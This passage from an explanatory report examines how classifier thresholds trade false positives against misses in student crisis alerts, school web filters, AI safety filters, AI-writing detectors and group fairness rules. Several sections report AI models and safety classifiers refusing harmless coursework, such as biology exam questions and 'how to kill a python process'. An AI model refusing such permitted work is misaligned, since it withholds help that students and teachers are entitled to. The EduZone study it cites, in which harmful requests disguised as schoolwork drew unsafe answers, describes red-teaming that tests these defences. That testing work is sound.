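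A high volume of messages and documents makes this worse. If a district's 10,000 students each wrote 20 a day, software with Cerebral's false-positive rate of about 0.27% would produce about 540 false alerts a day, or 2,700 in a school week. At the rate OpenAI found among ChatGPT's users, about 15 of those students would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The true rate among teenagers may be several times higher, but false alerts would still far outnumber the students in danger. Schoolwork on suicide or violence would add more false alerts.

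A district could not and should not phone a parent about every alert. A school counselor who knows the student can dismiss most false alerts without the student hearing of them, which limits the harm they do. If the software contacts parents or police directly, perhaps because no counselor is on duty at night, it needs a much higher threshold during those hours. The district should also record what happened after each alert, including the needless ones, because a count of alerts doesn't show how many students they helped.

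### Licensed services and general chatbots

A licensed service usually knows who the patient is, has clinicians on staff and can follow up the next day, so a low threshold for human review is practical. The most drastic actions are also rarer, since a clinician can phone the patient before anyone calls the police.

General chatbots can flag too many users for clinicians to review them all. If OpenAI had given each of the 1.2 million users it identified in a typical week five minutes with a clinician, it would have needed about 2,500 people working full-time, even with no false alarms. If only one flag in ten were right, it would have needed 25,000. At that scale, human review can cover only the most serious cases, so chatbots have to rely mainly on banners and better replies.

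A helpline referral also depends on someone answering. In 2020, the American national lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to Swaminathan and colleagues. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how chatbots handle crises, notes that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000. If a chatbot refuses to continue, many of them have no better care nearby.

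General moderation tools are a poor substitute for a crisis detector. In tests by Nelson and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation model caught between 10% and 92% of cases depending on the type of crisis, partly because it has no category for some types. The researchers conclude that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to act without human oversight. Requiring oversight is right for calls to parents or the police, but too strict for a helpline banner, which would come too late if it had to wait for a reviewer.

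## Coursework: studying subjects that filters are built to catch

Schools and universities teach genocide, sexual health, drug use, toxins and malware, and developers train content filters to detect all five. Because most coursework has nothing to do with these subjects, a filter can have a false-positive rate of 1% across a whole school and still block a third of what students write in one unit.

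### What an average of 1% can hide

Suppose students at one school send a homework assistant 100,000 harmless messages in a term. The filter runs at MIDDLE, so it flags 1% of them. The breakdown by subject is invented.

| Subject | Harmless messages | Flagged | False-positive rate | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% | 6 |
| Languages and literature | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% | 60 |
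| Most science | 22,000 | 110 | 0.5% | 60 |
| Most history | 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 120 |
| Genocide unit | 800 | 240 | 30% | 3,500 |
| Sexual health and drugs unit | 700 | 280 | 40% | 4,700 |
| Malware unit | 500 | 140 | 28% | 3,300 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 120 |

The three sensitive units account for 2% of the messages but 66% of the false positives. If errors were independent, a student who sent ten messages during the genocide unit would have a 97% chance of at least one wrongful block, compared with 0.5% for a student who sent ten mathematics questions.

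The last column shows the break-even ratio, which is how many times as bad as a false positive a miss must be for the filter to do as much good as harm. The calculation assumes that 0.01% of messages are harmful in every subject and that the filter catches 85% of them. A school that thinks a miss is 200 times as bad would keep the filter based on the average, although the filter does far more harm than good in the genocide unit. Abuse might be more common in that unit, because a few students could use the topic as cover. Even if it were ten times as common, the break-even ratio would be about 350, which is still above the school's 200.

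A random sample of 1,000 messages would include about eight from the genocide unit, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. Labeling 100 harmless messages from each sensitive unit would measure a rate of 30% to within about 9 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 1%.

### Clustering in a real filter

A small, unsigned test of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found the same pattern. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* counted how many of 120 questions the model's safety filter blocked. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions.

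| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. With 15 questions per subject, the true block rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 80%, but chance can't explain the gap between biology and mathematics. The overall block rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many questions came from each subject. Across biology, chemistry and medicine, the filter blocked 71% of questions. On a service where those three subjects made up 1.4% of questions and nothing else set off the filter, the overall block rate would be 1%. The test predates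 an update in August 2026 that made the filter much narrower.

Chatbots can refuse harmless questions even without a separate filter. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question, and notes that stronger safety training can make such refusals more common. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to stock refusal sentences in training data, which lead models to rely on superficial cues such as the word "shoot". Training on only the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable. A deployer who loosens a filter may therefore not help a student if the model behind it still refuses.

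*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken input on harmless requests that sound harmful. Gemini-2.5 wrongly refused 66.2% of them, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. The rates would be much lower on an ordinary service, since the benchmark deliberately collects difficult requests. The figures are more relevant to a course unit in which most questions sound harmful but aren't.

### How classroom assistants set moderation

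Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies lesson materials to schools in England, runs a lesson-planning assistant for teachers called Aila. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Aila's lessons are moderated. A separate AI agent scores each section of a lesson on a five-point scale, where 5 means no concern. A score below 5 in a "content guidance" category, such as upsetting material or discriminatory language, adds a note for the teacher. In a "toxic" category, such as encouraging violence, it blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff.

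Oak deliberately made the agent oversensitive because Aila produces material for pupils as young as five. Their age is a good reason to show guidance notes freely, since an unnecessary note takes up a few seconds of a teacher's time, but a weaker reason to block lessons at the slightest concern. Teachers are expected to read everything before pupils see it, so harmful content that the agent misses is less dangerous than it would be in a chatbot that children use directly.

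Repeated checks make blocking even more likely. If the agent wrongly scores 1% of sections as toxic, and the errors are independent, it will block almost 10% of ten-section lessons. The first check can also come too early. Clark and colleagues describe a religious studies lesson for 15- and 16-year-olds titled "weapons of mass destruction". The agent may block it on the title alone, although the finished lesson, which covers ethics and religious views, might get only a guidance note. Waiting until there is some content to score would prevent that error without changing the threshold, and no pupil would see anything in the meantime.

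The opposite risk is that a student disguises a harmful request as schoolwork. For *EduZone* (2026), Park, Han and colleagues generated thousands of such requests and sent them to ten models. On average, the models gave unsafe help in 40.5% of cases. Much of that came from academic misconduct, where the rate was 80.3%, so the total partly reflects the same disagreement over finished homework as the tests of ChatGPT's study mode. The rate for conventional harmful content was 33.3%, which is still too high for a filter to safely allow every request that looks like an assignment.

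### Who loses access to blocked websites

Schools have much longer experience with web filters, which usually block sites by category. In the United States, schools that accept federal discounts on internet equipment must keep children from seeing obscene images. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, found that many districts also block sex education, information about abortion, and resources for LGBTQ+ teenagers, including suicide prevention.

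*How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (The Markup, 2024) explains that filter companies sort sites into categories and each district decides which categories to block. The Markup reports that district records showed LGBTQ+ resources under "human sexuality" and "sexual content". Changing the threshold can't fix that, because the policy itself puts a support group in the same category as pornography.

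In Albuquerque, the school district's filter stopped an 11th grader from looking up *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court ruling that legalized same-sex marriage. WIRED's *Inside America’s School Internet Censorship Machine* (2023) also describes a student there whose searches for suicide-prevention help failed more than a dozen times in one night. The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too* (2024) reports that a teacher and her students could not reach online material because their district blocked archive.org, a large digital library.

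A national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, suggests that such experiences are common. About 70% of teachers and students said that web filters get in the way of assignments, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025). Nearly a third of teachers said their schools block content related to the LGBTQ+ community, and about half said their schools block information about sexual orientation and reproductive health. The survey measures what people noticed, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that filters block.

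Reports from students and teachers indicate that filtering affects some students more than others. About a third of students thought that content about immigrants was more likely to be blocked, and Black and Latino students were more likely to report disproportionate blocking of content about people of color. Three quarters of teachers said students use workarounds. One student, Aleeza Siddique, does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. A student whose only computer belongs to the school can't do that. The filter therefore restricts poorer students most, while determined students with their own devices can still reach the material it was meant to block.

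### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to loosen the threshold for a whole course, but this also loosens the filter for everything else students write there, including threats against classmates. A deployer can limit this effect by changing only the categories that the unit requires, such as violence and hate for a unit on genocide, and changing them back when the unit ends. But if essays that quote propaganda score as high as real abuse, no threshold will separate them.

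The teacher can instead supply context. In *AOR-Bench*, adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate of wrongful refusals in every model, although the tests used spoken requests, not student essays. The context should come from the teacher's account, not from a student's claim. A general label offers little protection against misuse. When Park and colleagues told models that they were acting as education assistants, the rate of unsafe answers fell only from 41.8% to 37.9%.

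A guard model that reads the syllabus would have more context for judging requests. The closest test in *EduZone* gave three guard models a written list of risks specific to education, which reduced unsafe answers by 22 to 30 points. Without the list, two of those models reduced them by only 6 and 7 points. But every request in the test had a harmful aim, so a guard model that blocked all schoolwork would have scored perfectly. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures wrongful refusals alongside harmful answers for this reason. A syllabus would mostly list what to allow, so the deployer would have to test the guard model on harmless work from the unit.

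The syllabus should describe tasks as well as topics. In *EduZone*, the curriculum topic explained less than 1% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, while the type of risk explained most of it. "Analyze how radio propaganda prepared listeners for violence" gives a guard model much more context than "genocide".

A quick override makes each false positive less harmful without changing the threshold. If a one-minute delay is a tenth as bad as a blocked question, a miss goes from 20 times as bad as a false positive to 200 times as bad, and the threshold can fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. An override would have saved one of Siddique's Spanish lessons, in which the filter blocked every Telemundo link the teacher had chosen and the class had to do something else. It works less well for homework at ten in the evening. In the hypothetical unit on genocide, a teacher would need four hours to approve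 240 messages at a minute each.

For most subjects, it probably works best to give the filter context from the teacher or syllabus and let teachers override the mistakes that remain. But asking a teacher to unblock a page about sexual health or sexual orientation can reveal something private, so schools should unblock those resources in advance, as districts already can with custom lists of permitted sites.

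### Subjects where a miss could harm other people

Whether a system should allow an essay on genocide can depend on whether it is coursework. Suppose a message from an unknown user has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the odds are ten times lower if it comes from a student doing assigned work. The student's message then has about a 1.1% chance of being harmful, below the 4.8% threshold, so the system should allow it.

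The same information about enrollment would not justify answering a request that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because it may make an attack less likely but wouldn't reduce the harm if one occurred. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is about one in a million. A request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of serving an attack would still have about a 1-in-10,000 chance after the same adjustment, which is a hundred times the threshold.

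Professional credentials don't establish a user's intent either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group of researchers whose work looked suspicious, without knowing whether they meant to develop a pathogen.

This argument applies only to answers that would give an attacker real help, and most of the material in a biology course would not. Anthropic nevertheless launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The filters for an earlier model were narrower. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes them as targeting extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear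 threats, and says they were not meant to block educational content.

Anthropic made false positives less harmful by sending blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 5. A student asking about giraffes would lose almost nothing from that switch. In the unsigned test, which ran through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer, so a false positive was worse for the user.

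In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. Changing the policy and classifier could remove many false positives while losing fewer catches than raising the threshold would. Anthropic states that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but the announcement doesn't include a catch rate. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so advanced students in those fields will notice the filter more than beginners.

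### Verified academic access

AI companies also offer looser safeguards to users they have verified, mostly through institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to vetted organizations and lists "institutionally supervised scientific education" among its approved uses, so a university laboratory course could qualify. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. In describing that program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

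Academic verification doesn't always loosen the filter. Under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a university or nonprofit lab can get free or discounted subscriptions for the whole lab, but biology and chemistry researchers remain limited to Opus-class models. A separate Anthropic program for life science professionals offers more permissive biology safeguards.

For computer security courses, a university can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier covers malware analysis and has no default limit on users, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. This tier might fit a course on analyzing malware, although Anthropic's description of intended users doesn't mention students. The tier for developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, requires background checks and is limited to 75 users, so it would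 not fit a large undergraduate course on writing them. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and they need a paid plan and government ID. Approval doesn't change the biology safeguards.

School students have almost no way into these security programs. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, requires individual applicants to be at least 18, and Anthropic admits only adults to Claude.ai. A company that makes a tutoring app can't get access for its students either. OpenAI forbids extending Daybreak to outside users or customer-facing products, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can write their own prompts. A 17-year-old in a school computing class will therefore usually get the standard filter, whatever the teacher has assigned.

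### AI-writing detectors

AI-writing detectors are classifiers meant to identify text a student did not write. A flag is an accusation against the student, so false positives matter much more than they do for a content filter.

The detector from Turnitin, a company best known for checking plagiarism, estimates how much of a document AI wrote. Since July 2024, scores below its published threshold of 20% have appeared only as an asterisk, with no text highlighted, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. K-12 Dive reported in 2023 that Turnitin had found more false positives in that range but did not disclose how many. A score of 30% means the software attributes 30% of the text to AI, not that there is a 30% chance the student cheated. Guides for teachers can blur this difference. For example, UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide states that a higher score means AI use is more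 likely.

Turnitin reports a false-positive rate of less than 1% for documents above the threshold, based on a check of 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT existed, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Old papers are a sensible choice because the students could not have used ChatGPT to write them. But Turnitin ran the check itself, and students may write differently now. The rate is also an average and may differ between groups of writers, which is the subject of *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026).

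Suppose 5,000 honest students each submit one essay. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 50 of them. If each student submits eight essays in a year, it wrongly flags 400 essays. If the errors are independent, those flags affect about 390 students, and over a degree with 30 essays, about 1,300 of the 5,000 would be flagged at least once.

In practice, the errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. Fewer students would then be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A disciplinary panel might take three flags as strong evidence of cheating when all three have the same innocent cause.

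Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites calculations by Bassett and colleagues (2026) for a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The proportion of its flags that are correct ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on the share of students using AI. By the precision formula, that proportion is 50% when about 1% of essays are AI-written and 95% when about 17% are.

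A university's own flag rate gives some indication of where it falls in that range, though the advisory argues that a university can't tell. If the false-positive rate is 1%, wrongful flags can't exceed 1% of all submissions. In the detector's first weeks in 2023, 9.6% of 38.5 million documents scored above 20%, so at most about one flag in ten would have been wrong. At a university where the detector flags only 2% of essays, up to half of the flags could be wrong. Both limits hold only if Turnitin's false-positive rate applies locally. A university could check this by running the detector on 2,000 of its own essays from before ChatGPT, which would measure a 1% rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and by looking at each department separately.

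If wrongly accusing a student is 20 times as bad as missing an AI-written essay, a university should bring a charge only when it is at least 95% sure. A flag that is right nine times in ten doesn't meet that standard. Such a flag could justify asking to see earlier drafts, as long as the teacher doesn't treat the request as a finding of guilt.

Washington State University canceled its AI detector in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes a university memo estimating that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the software had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. That is an upper estimate, because it assumes every assignment was honest. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used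 AI, but all of them had to go through a hearing without enough evidence to support the charge.

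## Whether groups should have their own thresholds

A deployer might give two groups different thresholds because mistakes do more harm in one group, because the classifier scores one group's messages too high, or because one group has a higher false-positive rate and the deployer wants to equalize the rates. Unequal harm justifies different thresholds, while inflated scores justify correcting the scores. People disagree about whether unequal error rates alone justify different thresholds.

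### Unequal harm and distorted scores

Minors were given a stricter filter than adults because of unequal harm. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal courts. A policymaker might think that jailing a single parent before trial does more harm than jailing someone without children, and therefore require a higher risk of reoffending before detaining the parent.

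On a public forum, a miss harms the readers and a false positive harms the writer. A gaming site that wants to protect 13-year-olds should therefore lower the threshold for messages they will see, whoever wrote them. In a chatbot conversation, the user usually bears both harms.

A different problem arises when a classifier's scores are distorted for one group. Suppose the difference between its logits is 2 too high for messages in a certain dialect. A dialect message with a 4.8% chance of being harmful then scores 27%. If the deployer uses a cut-off of 4.8% for everyone, the system flags dialect messages with as little as a 0.7% chance of being harmful, a standard seven times as strict. The deployer could restore equal treatment by raising the cut-off for the dialect to 27% or by subtracting 2 from the logit difference for dialect messages.

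COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, has this kind of distortion. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a judge who ignores sex when reading the score will treat women more harshly than equally risky men.

### The case for equal error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, a standard that requires every group to have the same catch rate and the same false-positive rate. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, covers only the people who deserve the good outcome, who in moderation are the writers of harmless messages. It therefore requires equal false-positive rates but lets catch rates differ.

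Hardt and colleagues reject the simpler standard of flagging the same share of each group's messages. A system could meet that standard by flagging harmful messages from one group and random messages from another. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but it would fail the simpler standard if harmful messages were more common in one group.

They also argue that equalized odds gives a company a reason to pay for better data on groups whose language its classifier handles poorly. Members of these groups are wrongly flagged, and under equalized odds, the worst-served group limits how well the classifier can perform for everyone.

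Their method adjusts a finished classifier, using its scores, the true labels and each person's group. It draws an ROC curve for each group. Where the curves cross, one threshold per group gives all groups the same true-positive and false-positive rates. Elsewhere, the method must choose randomly between two thresholds for at least one group.

Suppose the best setting for dialect speakers catches 76% of harmful messages and flags 4% of harmless ones, while STRICT catches 95% and flags 5% for other users. To equalize the rates, the system can apply STRICT to a random four fifths of the other users' messages and let the rest through. Their catch rate is then 0.8 × 95% = 76%, and their false-positive rate is 0.8 × 5% = 4%. The system now misses 24% of their harmful messages instead of 5%, and dialect speakers are no better off. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) argues more generally that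 a classifier adjusted in this way performs no better than it originally did for the weakest group, and often worse.

Equal opportunity is less drastic because it needs only one threshold per group and no random choices. Under either standard, though, the filter becomes more accurate for dialect speakers only if the company responds by improving the classifier.

### The case for one probability threshold

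Corbett-Davies and Goel would treat equally risky people alike. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then apply the same threshold to everyone, unless mistakes are more harmful in some cases than in others.

This policy usually produces unequal error rates. The table shows the results for two groups in the running example, with a miss counting as 20 false positives. Weighted error totals are per 100,000 messages, in units of one false positive.

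| | Group with 5% harmful | Group with 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting | STRICT | MIDDLE |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 85% |
| Precision | 50% | 30% |
| Cost of errors | 9,750 | 2,495 |
| Cost with the other group's setting | 15,950 | 5,475 |

A harmless message from the group with more harm is five times as likely to be flagged as one from the other group, although both groups face the same 4.8% standard. Giving both groups STRICT would equalize these rates, but only 1.2% of the extra flags would be correct, and the loss from errors for the group with less harm would more than double. Giving both groups MIDDLE would let through messages with an average 12% chance of being harmful.

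Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. Two groups face the same standard if the system treats their messages the same way at the threshold, or margin, but a false-positive rate averages over all harmless messages, including those far from the threshold. Suppose the group with 5% harm starts to send five times as many harmless messages, and the extra ones are all about the weather and never flagged. The group's false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, even though the system treats each message as before.

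Corbett-Davies and Goel work through the cost of equal rates with the Broward County data. If the right threshold for detaining a defendant were a 25% risk of violent crime, equalizing false-positive rates would require thresholds of 17% and 31%. White defendants would face the stricter one, and Black communities would bear much of the crime committed by the riskier defendants whom courts released. (The paper attaches the two numbers to the wrong groups in one sentence, but the surrounding argument makes the direction clear.)

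In a rewritten version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to college admissions. They prove that when a college wants both academic preparation and diversity, common parity rules almost always lead to a policy that some alternative beats on both. They say their critique also applies in spirit to rules that require only approximate parity.

Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measured how often a classifier's decisions differ from those that a single threshold on the true probabilities would produce. The decisions differed more often as they gave more weight to group parity. They warn that a rule designed to equalize outcomes by race can leave women of the advantaged race worse off.

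### Why the measures conflict

A deployer might hope to equalize precision as well as both error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this is generally impossible:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and $\pi$ the base rate. The equation rearranges the earlier formula for the ratio of correct flags to false ones. If both groups in the table had a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 15%, their false-positive rates would have to be 4.5% and 0.43%. When base rates differ, a classifier that makes both correct and false flags can't match all three measures across groups. It can match two, as equalized odds does by matching false-positive and miss rates and letting precision differ.

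A dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool made by Northpointe, prompted this work. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision and equal miss rates would have made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The equation doesn't determine which of these measures a court or platform should allow to differ between groups.

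### Weak scores and biased labels

A single threshold can still harm people if the scores leave out information. Suppose a classifier can't distinguish friendly uses of a reclaimed slur from attacks, and scores every message that contains it at 10%. If one in ten of these messages is an attack, the score is well calibrated, and a 4.8% threshold flags every one of these messages. The group that uses the word among friends gets nine false positives for every attack caught. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such cases to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighborhood alone and turns away creditworthy Black borrowers. The incentive argument for equal error rates is most persuasive here, because better data could reduce the harm.

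However, a gap in false-positive rates is poor evidence of this problem. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending, the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, but the AUC was also slightly higher (0.76 against 0.75). A deployer learns more by comparing how well the classifier ranks harmful messages above harmless ones within each group.

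Biased labels undermine both approaches. Biswas and colleagues point out that the single-threshold argument depends on outcomes that someone can record objectively, such as whether a search of a car found a weapon. Whether a message is abusive, though, is usually a matter of judgment. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English.

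Suppose two groups have the same true base rate of 0.5%, but annotators wrongly mark 1.5% of one group's harmless messages as harmful. That group's base rate then appears to be 2%, and a deployer who relies on the vendor's error rates will choose STRICT instead of MIDDLE. Equalizing error rates wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the classifier flags 5% of the group's harmless messages, including all those that annotators wrongly marked as harmful, the measured false-positive rate is only about 3.6%. The deployer needs new labels from people who know the group's dialect.

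### Dialect and identity terms

The older evidence of bias, which Sabadin and colleagues review, is strong. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can learn to treat the names of identity groups as signs of toxicity because abusive training examples mention them so often. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues reported that a widely used toxicity scorer rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

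Newer guard models have not solved the problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested three of them, along with a keyword list and a toxicity classifier, in eleven languages. The table shows results for the two larger guard models in four of those languages. The harmless cases, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it, resemble hate speech, and the hateful ones contain no slurs or profanity.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hateful missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hateful missed | AUC |
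|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |
| German | 31% | 16% | 0.78 | 65% | 6% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 |

Both models flagged the fewest harmless messages in Hindi, so Hindi speakers would appear best treated in an audit that counted only false positives. But a classifier with an AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing, and no threshold can make it a useful filter. The cases are clear enough for native speakers to classify well, with individual speakers having a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on harmful and harmless cases) of 92% in Hindi and 86% in Arabic.

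The gap between languages is too large to dismiss, despite several caveats. These rates would be far lower on ordinary messages, and the guard models were built to screen chatbot requests, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that sells safety software.

In the same test, the toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold treated the two languages very differently. Separate thresholds could remove that difference, but they would do little to reduce the total number of errors, because the classifier ranked the cases only slightly better than chance in every language.

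Identity terms still lead to errors in English too. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. Hu gives an example in which two models flagged a harmless personal disclosure, while a third let through an exclusionary statement with no slur.

The recent evidence on African American English comes mainly from systems related to guard models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that they matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in text with many features of the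 dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research on disproportionate flagging for harmful content but doesn't measure it in current guard models. These studies make a similar bias in guard models likely but don't establish its size.

### Group thresholds for AI-writing detectors

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) tested separate thresholds on texts sorted into 60 groups by length, formality, sentiment and the personality traits that another model inferred from the writing. Its algorithm, FairOPT, adjusts each group's threshold to improve accuracy and F1, then checks whether the gaps between groups are small enough. Across nine detectors, the average gap in false-positive rates between the best- and worst-treated groups fell from 95 percentage points to 43. Accuracy fell only slightly,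 from 63.8% with a fixed threshold of 0.5 to 63.4%.

Separate thresholds may not account for most of the improvement. For the 15 groups defined by length and personality alone, FairOPT set thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998. The researchers compared it with single thresholds of 0.5 and 0.29. A single threshold of 0.98 would also have reduced false positives and probably narrowed the gap, but they did not report that comparison.

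The groups were also small, averaging about 80 test texts each, half of them written by people. If each of 60 groups had 40 human texts and a true false-positive rate of 10%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points. A gap of 43 points is still very large, and a detector that is right 63% of the time on a balanced test is not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone, whatever the thresholds.

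*READER* (2026) found that most of the detectors it tested were less accurate with one threshold than with a separate one for each subject area, which offers some support for adjusting thresholds to the type of text. *READER* chose all these thresholds using the answers to the test, so the figures are a best case. *MoSEs* (2025) estimates a threshold for each text from features of its style. Flagging a text when its score passes an individual threshold is the same as subtracting that threshold from the score and using zero as the cut-off for every text, so a style-based threshold is a way of correcting the score.

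### Multicalibration

Correcting scores for one group at a time can miss errors where groups overlap. Suppose a classifier gives 4,000 messages a score of 10%.

| | No identity term | Identity term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 40 of 1,000 harmful | 160 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Dialect | 160 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The score is correct on average for each dialect and for messages with and without identity terms. But only 4% of the dialect messages with identity terms are harmful. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the system should not flag any of these 1,000 messages, but it flags them all.

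Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the score to be accurate within every group on a long list, including overlapping ones. For each group $g$ and each score $v$,

$$\big|P(\text{harmful}\mid \text{score}=v,\ g)-v\big|\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The algorithm looks for a group and a score range where the average score differs from the actual rate of harm by more than $\alpha$, and shifts those scores by the difference. In the table, it would lower the score of dialect messages with identity terms from 10% to 4%. It then searches again, because one correction can upset another group's scores. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of messages affected multiplied by the square of the shift. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

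After the corrections, the deployer can apply one probability threshold to everyone. The deployer can also define the groups by features of the message, such as its language, its length or whether it contains an identity term, so the system doesn't always need to know who wrote it.

The tolerance has to be small when the threshold is low. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, messages scored at zero could have a 5% chance of being harmful, which is above the 4.8% threshold. Measuring a rate near 4.8% to within 1 point takes about 1,750 labels for each group and score range, which limits how many groups a deployer can include.

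Multicalibration also doesn't make a weak classifier informative. If 0.5% of Arabic messages are harmful and the classifier can hardly tell which ones, an accurate score for nearly every message will be close to 0.5%. A threshold of 4.8% would then let almost everything through. Correcting the scores would spare Arabic speakers many false positives, but they would have little protection until someone trained a better model. Biased labels would also remain a problem, because the algorithm corrects scores toward the annotators' labels.

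### Age, context and protected groups

Thresholds based on context raise the fewest objections. A deployer knows whether a message comes from a counseling service or a history course, and can measure error rates and the harm errors cause in each setting without classifying anyone by identity.

Age-based thresholds require an age check, which is subject to the errors described earlier. The difference in harm between age groups can still justify these thresholds, and child-safety laws often require different treatment. A strict setting for teenagers is also a temporary burden because everyone passes through each age band, whereas a rule based on race would burden the same people for life.

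Under the Constitution's equal protection clause, American courts closely scrutinize government decisions based on race or sex, including those made by public schools and state universities. In 2023, the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note. A state university that set a different threshold for each race in its AI-writing detector would probably face a serious legal challenge.

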